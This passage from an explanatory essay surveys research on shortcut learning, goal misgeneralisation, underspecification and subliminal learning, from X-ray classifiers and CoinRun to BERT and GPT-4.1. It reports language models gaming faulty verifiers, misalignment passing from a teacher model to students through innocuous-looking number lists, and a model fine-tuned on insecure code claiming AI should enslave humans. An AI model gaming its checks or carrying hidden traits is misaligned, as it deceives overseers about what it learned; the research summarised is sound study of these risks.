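The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on familiar sources, but this improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise and the differences between its rows may be partly due to chance. The gap between the two columns is well established for every unbalanced set.

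A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from each of Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. Differences in scanning or image compression may have left traces throughout the images.

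The same problem appeared in models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on a dataset from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected that dataset to contain fewer spurious correlations.

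### The coin at the end of the level

A shortcut affects what a classifier recognises, and in a system that acts, it can affect what the system pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

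When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the reward even though the reward was correct throughout. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases in which a system stops functioning in new surroundings.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

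The agent could also have been heading for the wall rather than simply running to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent kept going and passed through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Like the small red ball in Sober's toy, the permeable wall separated two properties that had always gone together.

The training method used two networks, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The program used the critic's estimates to train the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Both networks learned from the same levels and neither learned to track the coin, but the actor's behaviour fitted "move right" while the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall".

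Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The agent did not need to represent the coin during training, because running right was always enough. It would therefore be misleading to describe the agent as noticing the coin and preferring something else.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that training with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a related experiment needed more variation. An agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to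 that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, the agent still used location as a guide until that region was quite large.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Judging by its behaviour, the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means to the reward.

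In the original CoinRun training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so every reward in a training log could be described as a reward for reaching either one. Researchers had to move the coin to learn which description the agent's behaviour followed.

### Language and reasoning models

The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, as were the language models that Geirhos and colleagues discussed in 2020. One of them, BERT, did better than chance at choosing between arguments by checking for words such as "not". That finding is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, but studies of newer models suggest that the general pattern of relying on shortcuts has persisted.

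In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib (2025) examined the grammatical patterns of instructions. If training questions about one subject usually have the same sequence of nouns, verbs and adjectives, a model may associate that sequence with the subject, and the association can sometimes override what the words mean. In OLMo-2 models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, an artificial correlation of this kind lowered performance on questions about named entities. On part of a widely used instruction dataset, Shaib also found the effect in OLMo-2, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. The last two are far larger than BERT, although newer models have replaced them.

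Safety training can also create shortcuts. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) studies reasoning models that learn to refuse requests because of particular words or formatting. Such a model may refuse a harmless request that contains an alarming word. The study covers two kinds of cue in openly available models, and its stated limitations include other cues that models might exploit, such as position and style.

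A reasoning model's shortcut may lie in how it reaches an answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a response as shortcut reasoning if the answer passes when the prompt contains a hint or the automatic checker has a loophole, but fails once that help is removed. This is the same method as moving the coin. The test could miss a model that copies the hint but could have solved the problem without it, because its answer would pass both times.

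*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses small models to create conditions in which steps can be skipped. The models learned to work out expressions such as (a − b) × c in two stages, in arithmetic that wraps round at 38 as a clock does at 12. For some values of c, a model can often guess the result without working out the bracket, and the models depended less on the intermediate step for those values than for the full range of problems. Skipping the bracket is sound when c is 0, because the answer is then always 0. When c is 19, the result is 0 only if the bracket gives an even number, so always answering 0 is a shortcut in the full sense, because it fails for odd numbers.

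Reinforcement learning adds another source of shortcuts, because the checker that gives the reward may have weaknesses. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models trained on tasks with checkable answers. The tasks required the models to work out a general rule, but some produced answers that satisfied the checker without doing so. This became more common on harder tasks and when the models used more computation to answer. The researchers could also induce the behaviour through the training signal. These systems score well because the reward is faulty, unlike the CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct and who scored badly on it.

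A model may also score highly because it saw the test questions during training. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some models did better on public mathematics tests than on equivalent unpublished ones. The gap was larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the test examples. This is closer to memorisation than to a shortcut, and new questions of the same kind are enough to detect it. The review also describes models that fell back on familiar associations when arithmetic problems used unfamiliar symbols. New questions in ordinary notation would not detect that shortcut.

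### Better data and advance searches

Shortcuts can be avoided once someone has identified the correlation behind them. Moving a few coins changed what the agent pursued, and equalising pneumonia rates between hospitals removed the advantage of recognising the hospital. The same approach works on logical reasoning. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) added carefully chosen counterexamples to its training data, which reduced the correlation between the number of rules in a problem and whether the conclusion was provable from 0.277 to 0.019. The paper warns that a model may still find more complicated patterns that such balancing leaves in place.

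Scale and pretraining may also help. A larger and more varied dataset is more likely to contain exceptions to a spurious correlation, and longer training gives a model more time to learn from them, as in the XOR simulations. Pretraining could also make the intended feature more available before training on the task begins, so a network that can already recognise thousands of kinds of object may not need the background to identify a bird.

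The evidence that more data or pretraining removes shortcuts in general is weaker. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that shortcuts rarely disappear when datasets grow, and that pretraining had not solved the problem in BERT and GPT-2. Hermann and colleagues found that the availability of the background still mattered in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Shaib's results include much larger models than these. Collecting ten times as much data from the same sources does not remove a correlation that runs through most of it.

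A developer can also look for a known correlation before training starts. Counting backgrounds in the bird pictures would reveal the 950 matches, comparing the two hospitals would reveal the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%, and listing the coin's positions would show that it never moved. Such a search can show that a shortcut is possible, but not that a model would take it. The possibility is often reason enough to change the data.

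The search works less well for correlations that nobody has thought of. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images by hand to discover that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable X-rays with the colours inverted. A network could tell these X-rays from those of the inpatient wards every time. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* removed several known differences between COVID-19 and pneumonia X-rays, including large differences in age and the position of the lungs in the image, but its models could still identify the source. Removing a feature may also leave substitutes for it. A tool that Amazon once built to assess job applicants favoured men, and deleting applicants' names did not help because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

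Testing a model in a new place is the usual safeguard against shortcuts, but it fails when the spurious correlation holds everywhere. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. A model that relied on the tubes might do well on past X-rays from every hospital but miss collapsed lungs in patients who had not yet been treated.

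## Why the same data can teach different learners different things

If every training X-ray of a collapsed lung also shows a chest tube, a model can fit the data equally well by detecting the collapse or the tube, so something other than the data determines which rule it learns. Researchers call this underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) applied the term to training procedures that can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in fields including medical imaging, language processing and genetics.

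When several rules fit the data equally well, the one a learner settles on depends partly on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favor some of those rules over others. The architecture, the starting parameters, the order of the examples and any earlier training can all affect the result. The second premise of the argument from complete training records was that a learner's training environment determines what it comes to exploit. If "environment" means the training data, underspecification directly challenges that premise.

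### Two cues that always agree

A model with two parameters illustrates how starting values can determine which cues a learner relies on. The model receives two cues, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example, the two cues and the correct output are either all +1 or all −1, so any w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

Because the cues are always equal, the gradient is the same for both parameters, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step. The difference between w₁ and w₂ stays at its starting value throughout training.

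| Starting parameters (w₁, w₂) | Final parameters | Output when x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | +1 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | −1 |

All three models processed the same examples in the same order and ended with a loss of zero. But when the cues conflict, the first model favors neither, the second follows the first cue, and the third follows the second cue.

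The architecture also affects what a network learns. If the network doubles the second cue before it reaches w₂, that cue becomes more available in Hermann and colleagues' sense. When training starts from (0, 0), w₂ then grows twice as fast as w₁ and each unit of w₂ has twice the effect, so the second cue ends up supplying four-fifths of the output.

A developer could reduce the influence of the starting values by adding a small penalty on large parameters, a common form of regularisation. In the original model, the penalty would gradually shrink the difference between w₁ and w₂, and all three versions would end up close to (0.5, 0.5). The developer could also add a few examples in which the cues disagreed. If the correct output followed x₁ in those examples, only (1, 0) would fit all the data, and the starting values would no longer affect the result.

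### One hundred copies of BERT

Starting values and the order of the data can have similar effects in real language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second. All 100 copies began from the same pretrained model. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the starting parameters of the small output layer added for the task and in the random grouping of examples into batches.

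On new pairs of the familiar kind, the copies had almost the same accuracy, between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used pairs designed to test whether a model used grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On swaps of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A copy that scored zero classified every swapped sentence as implied by the original.

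Some of the copies had learned to use syntax, while others relied on something close to a list of the words in each sentence. Later work described in *Understanding the Inner Workings* found that these two groups sit in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of parameter settings where the loss is low, separated by settings where it is higher. More training of the same kind might not move a model from one basin to the other. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a learner with a weak inductive bias is equally likely to settle at any of many such low points.

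In the first set of scores, all 100 copies gave much the same answers to familiar questions, but the second set shows that they had reached those answers by different rules. The first set alone would have supported the engineer's claim that a model's behaviour is determined by its dataset and "nothing else".

Comparisons between random seeds can also exaggerate such differences, because a test set is only a sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 if the supply of test questions were unlimited, so about 93% of the variance came from the choice of questions. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences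 between runs. Noise of this kind cannot explain a range of 66 points, because even on a test with only 100 questions, chance would typically move a score by about five points.

The data can also make such disagreements more or less likely. Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis studied this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2025), using grammatical tasks such as turning statements into questions. "The dog will sleep" becomes "Will the dog sleep?" whether a model moves the first auxiliary verb (a surface rule) or the main one (the grammatical rule). In "The dog that can bark will sleep", only the grammatical rule gives a correct question. Training data with many clauses embedded in the middle of sentences pushed models towards the grammatical rule, and simpler data pushed them towards the surface rule. With mixtures of the two, the outcome varied between random seeds. So whether the data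 fix the rule for a given kind of network depends on how clearly they favour it.

### Liking owls because of numbers

Someone reading McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs could have thought of both rules. In *subliminal learning*, however, a model acquires a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) first gave a trait to one copy of a language model, the teacher, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a filter discarded every reply that contained anything else. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

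The students often shared their teacher's preference. In the experiments with GPT-4.1, they mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version of the study published in *Nature* that April. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This comparison rules out the possibility that training on lists of numbers makes a model talk about owls regardless of which model wrote them.

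Cloud and colleagues also inspected many examples by hand to check whether their filter had missed something, and found no sign of the trait. Language models did not reliably detect it either, whether asked to classify the data or given examples in a prompt. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems.

The effect extended to more worrying traits. One teacher had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, meaning it gave harmful or hostile answers. Students trained on its reasoning about math problems also gave misaligned answers, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students trained on the reasoning of well-behaved teachers did not give such answers. Misalignment also passed to students through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as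 666.

Most importantly for the second premise, the result depended on which model was the student. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the teacher's preference for an animal to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but the same numbers did not pass it on to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to teachers and students with the same base model or "behaviourally matched" ones.

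### How numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why the student's starting point matters. If the teacher and student began with the same parameters, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified version of the reasoning takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that shows how quickly each output on the training inputs changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. To reduce the squared difference, gradient descent moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is:

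Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the direction of the teacher's change, unless the trait had no effect on those outputs.

In a made-up example with two parameters, a and b, a model's liking for owls equals a, and the number of sevens it writes depends on a + b. Both parameters start at 0 in the teacher and the student. An instructor raises the teacher's a to 1, which also raises its a + b to 1. The student then trains only on the numbers the teacher writes. Gradient descent raises the student's a and b equally until they add up to 1, so each becomes 0.5, and the student has half the teacher's liking for owls.

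In a second model, the score for sevens is b − a. Training on the same numbers raises b to 0.5 and lowers a to −0.5, which weakens this student's preference for owls. The list has the same surplus of sevens in both cases, so a person reading it could not tell how it would affect a model without knowing how that model connects sevens with owls.

The theorem covers one small step and assumes that the student learns from the teacher's exact outputs. It shows a pull towards the teacher, but real students take many steps on filtered samples of text, so the effect may be too small to notice. Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on images of digits or on the teacher's outputs that stood for digits.

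An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a particular direction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a student trained on numbers generated by a model with this instruction learns a similar shift. When they undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. They also added each teacher's shift to a copy of the model that had not been trained on the numbers. For four animals, this produced no preference, and neither did training on the numbers. The researchers could predict these failures by testing the model, but not by examining the numbers alone.

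A more radical explanation treats the teacher as a random network that happens to turn preferences into patterns of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), this is why the student needs the same starting parameters, and why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

Both claims now look too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small Pythia models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. For each comparison, they counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than every control student's.

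| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

In the last row, chance alone would rarely have put more than about 2% of the students above every control. The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is far stronger with one. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that also damaged the students' general command of language, so these figures may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

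Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had roughly the same frequencies. In the Pythia family of models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. So in some models, much of the signal lies in how often each number appears, which anyone can count, although these counts contain no reference to dogs or owls.

A student's earlier training affects what it learns, even when its architecture and starting parameters stay the same. Tang and colleagues trained students from different checkpoints of the same pretraining run. Numbers generated by a teacher from a late checkpoint usually produced a stronger preference in students from late checkpoints than in students from early ones. The checkpoint at step 85,000 was better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one.

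### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of the experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original parameters W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank of the correction, and α helps set its size. For a square matrix with 1,000 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

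Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA. They trained students at ranks from 1 to 512 on 10,000 lists of numbers, and the acquired preference strengthened and then weakened as rank increased. With Qwen2.5 and a teacher that loved cats, the share of answers that mentioned cats rose to 39.0% at rank 8 and fell to 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% for the original model. Other animals peaked at higher ranks, and dolphins showed no effect at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

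Nief and colleagues also found that the transfer of the teacher's preference depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction before the user's first message. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The researchers trained students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. They trained each student with the default prompt, with no system prompt or with one that identified the model as ChatGPT, and then tested it in all three settings. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves at rank 32. The baseline for the original model was 8.9%.

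| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student trained with the Qwen prompt talked about wolves in half of its answers when that prompt was present and in about an eighth without it. The lower rate may not reflect any acquired preference, because the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same with no prompt. Using the same prompt in training and testing did not always produce transfer, as the ChatGPT prompt produced none for owls and cats.

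In some of these students, most of the preference for an animal depended on the student's own name, "Qwen", in the prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA correction only at that word, most of the effect disappeared, and when they switched it on only there, most of the effect remained. The name appears in an introductory sentence that is identical in every example, so someone looking for the source of the preference would probably skip it and study the numbers, which vary.

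The inverted U seems to have come from the design of the experiment. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, for every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reproduced the curve and then chose a suitable learning rate for each rank. Transfer was then no longer weak at the lowest ranks, and it fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on about 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

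Full fine-tuning could pass on the preference too, but it needed far more data. With 500,000 different lists, students at every rank Feng and colleagues tested acquired a strong preference, and so did the fully fine-tuned student. Going through 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect at the higher ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable parameters can memorise a small set of lists. Each new list makes memorising harder, so imitating the teacher, including its preference, becomes simpler. The low-rank student has less room to memorise.

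They selected the learning rate that gave the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherent text, so their results show how much can transfer under favourable settings. An ordinary developer might see less. In other experiments too, the effect was not confined to low ranks. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students based on Qwen3-VL trained on 100,000 lists. The average gain in the log-probability of the target answer fell only slightly, from 3.87 nats at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. These gains multiply the answer's probability by about 48 and 31, respectively.

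The choice of optimiser also matters. Nief and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all obtained subliminal learning with plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues had concluded that it requires an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, such as Adam. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists transferred the preference with plain gradient descent but not with a version of Adam at any of the eight learning rates they tried.

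The effect therefore also occurs without LoRA, so "artifact" is the wrong word if it means something found only under LoRA. But Nief and colleagues were right that the effect is fragile, which matters most to anyone who hopes to read a model's dispositions from its data. A model trained on the same lists can acquire a preference or fail to, depending on the rank, learning rate, optimiser and system prompt. The data still matter a great deal. Nief and colleagues found that results varied more between sets of numbers generated with different random seeds than between training runs with different seeds on the same numbers.

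It is less clear how far this applies to more complicated traits. Most of the experiments concern favourite animals, which the *Nature* study lists as a limitation. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that methods that trace behaviour back to individual examples cannot reliably filter out the effect.

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

The misaligned teacher in Cloud and colleagues' experiments came from earlier research that used harmful training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The resulting model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

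Nief and colleagues cite later work that found the same effect in several families and sizes of model. In another study they cite, which involved no harmful material, some of the models trained on outdated bird names began to answer as if they lived in the period when people used those names.

A reader could easily see that the code was insecure, or that the bird names were old, but it was much harder to see how broadly a model would generalize from them. At least two rules fit Betley and colleagues' insecure code data: writing insecure code when asked for a program, and acting against the user's interests in general. Both rules lead to the same answers to programming requests but different answers to a question about health.

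The training method can change which of these rules a model learns. Feng and colleagues describe a study in which Anna Soligo and others added a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, and obtained a model whose misbehaviour stayed within a narrow domain. The penalty discourages changes to unrelated answers. Without it, the broader rule seems to be easier for the model to learn. This is part of the model's inductive bias, and nobody could have found it in the code.

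In Feng and colleagues' experiments, penalties on large changes to the parameters made students acquire more of the teacher's hidden preference, so such penalties do not always make unintended learning narrower. Their explanation is that regularisation favours simple changes, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. If so, a developer needs to know which change is simpler for the model to predict whether a penalty will narrow or broaden what the model learns.

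### The same answers under a different prompt

Betley and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which the insecure code stayed the same, but the user asked for it for a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure code was now what the user wanted, rather than something harmful given to an unsuspecting user.

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses this difference. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for a trait they do not want the model to acquire, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In a demonstration by Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025), every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model that it always spoke Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was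 removed.

The size of the updates probably explains this. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.05 when the prompt is in English and contains no instruction. By the measure used for the spam filter, a Spanish training answer then produces an update of size 0.95. If the added instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the update shrinks to 0.05. The capital letters are still unexpected, so they keep changing the model. The instruction therefore greatly reduces the weight of Spanish in the effective training distribution and barely changes the weight of capital letters, although both appear in every answer.

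These results are less of a problem for the argument from complete training records than subliminal learning is, because the prompts are part of the data and any reasonable log would include them. A reader who saw only the answers would miss the difference, but one who saw the prompts too could notice it and might even predict the result. Predicting it would require knowing what the model already expected in response to each prompt, which again depends on the model.

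### Starting parameters in the training log

A defender of the argument could reply that a full log also records the code, the random seeds and the starting parameters. If "environment" covers all of these, the second premise is hard to deny, because a faithful rerun would produce the same model.

The reply saves the second premise but undermines the third, that a reader can read from the record whatever the record fixes. The third premise holds for the two-cue model, where anyone who knows the starting parameters can subtract one from the other and tell which cue the trained model will follow. With BERT, the logs of the best and worst copies might differ in having a seed of 17 instead of 18, and a reader can't learn anything about grammar by looking at either number. The seed helps determine whether the model will use syntax, but that effect is hard to work out from the seed, much as the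 factors of a product of two large primes are hard to work out from the product.

A researcher could answer the question by testing the original model on swapped sentences. Rerunning the training, given enough computing power, and testing the resulting model would also work, but the answer would still come from the test, so the rerun would be unnecessary.

Repeating a training run exactly is also hard. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When developers spread training over a different number of processors, they change the order of many such additions, and the small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

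Tang and colleagues encountered this when they retrained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, using the original seeds and software version but eight processors instead of 32. The new model developed in a similar way to the original. However, subliminal learning passed preferences between the two only about as strongly as between models that had the same starting parameters but saw the data in different orders.

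They also found errors in the public record. The model's developers had released three versions that supposedly used new starting parameters. The files saved before training did contain new parameters, but by the first step of training the original model's parameters had replaced them, so the three versions did not differ from the original as described.

A second rerun used a newer version of the software with what looked like the same settings. But the new version lowered the learning rate on a different schedule, so the learning rate summed over the whole run was about 6% higher. Tang and colleagues inferred this from the trained model, using parameters reserved for tokens that never occur in the training text. No data changes these parameters, so they only shrink, at a pace that depends on the learning rate. In the newer model they had shrunk too much.

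## Predicting what a learner exploits from its training task

Someone who knows what a system had to do to succeed can often predict how it will behave before examining the system or its history in detail. Evolutionary psychologists do this when they work forwards from an ancestral problem to the design of the mind, as with incest avoidance. Tooby and Cosmides (2000), in *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, argue that neuroscientists need the same reasoning to work out what brain circuits do.

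Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a neuroscientist who began a talk by claiming that nobody would expect jealousy to be a basic emotion like fear or disgust. They reply that the theory of sexual selection predicts that it would be, especially for males, in species whose parents invest heavily in their young. Biologists have seen mate guarding in various birds, fish, insects and mammals. The same reasoning rules out a complex brain mechanism that evolved for reading, because writing is only a few thousand years old.

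Comparing species can provide a clear test. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird of the crow family, buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later. It needs a good memory for places to find them, and nutcrackers did better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that rely much less on buried seeds.

### Task analysis in four steps

This method is called task analysis, and it has four steps:

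1. Describe the problem the learner had to solve and the conditions in which it had to solve it.
2. Work out what a good solver would be sensitive to in those conditions.
3. Derive a prediction that other accounts would not make, preferably about errors.
4. Test the prediction.

The third step matters most. Almost any theory of language models predicts that they will write grammatical English, so finding that they do is not evidence for one theory over another.

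The clearest application to language models is by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. Following the psychologist John Anderson, they describe a problem by the system's goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, the goal is to predict each word from the words before it (autoregression), the environment is text from the Internet, and the limits are those of a neural network. They leave fine-tuning aside because pretraining lasts much longer and so, they conjecture, shapes the model more.

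### From next-word prediction to ciphers

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers in online forums. Each coded message has only one correct solution, so it should not matter whether the hidden sentence is common or unusual.

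McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter to a language model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to a product:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how likely the coded message would be if a given sentence were the solution. For a perfect decoder, this is zero for every sentence except the correct one, so the second factor, how common the sentence is, makes no difference. A neural network's estimates are less exact, so several sentences remain possible, and the second factor favours the more common ones.

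Suppose that a coded sentence ends with "a bridge of their owl", and that "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" at that point in ordinary text. If the model's knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" by 100 to 1, "own" still wins by 10 to 1. The model gives the correct answer only if its knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" by more than 1,000 to 1. (These figures are invented, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models actually carry out this calculation.)

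They derived three predictions from this analysis. Accuracy should be higher when the correct answer is probable text. It should also be higher on common tasks, because a model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate the first factor less accurately. The probability of the input should matter less, because networks can often handle unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones.

To test the predictions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve regardless of the words involved. The most probable set of inputs was 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make a less probable set, they replaced some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones, producing sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least probable set, they shuffled the words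 of those altered sentences, keeping the first and last in place. Because language models process tokens rather than letters, the researchers also checked that the models could spell, and both spelled more than 99% of 1,000 test words correctly.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences in rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Also as predicted, when the researchers put an unlikely word in an otherwise ordinary sentence, both models gave the more likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", for example, and "otters" into "others". The difficulty of ciphers alone would explain why the models made errors, but not why those errors favored likely words.

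The effect of task frequency was even larger. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example of a shift cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. Difficulty cannot explain the pattern, because a shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3 or 13.

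Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Making an acronym | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Applying a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | Similar formula with no special use: 0% |

Reverse alphabetical order might simply be harder, so it helps to compare it with sorting numbers. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. If frequency is what matters, GPT-4 should sort numbers about equally well in either direction, and it did, scoring 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

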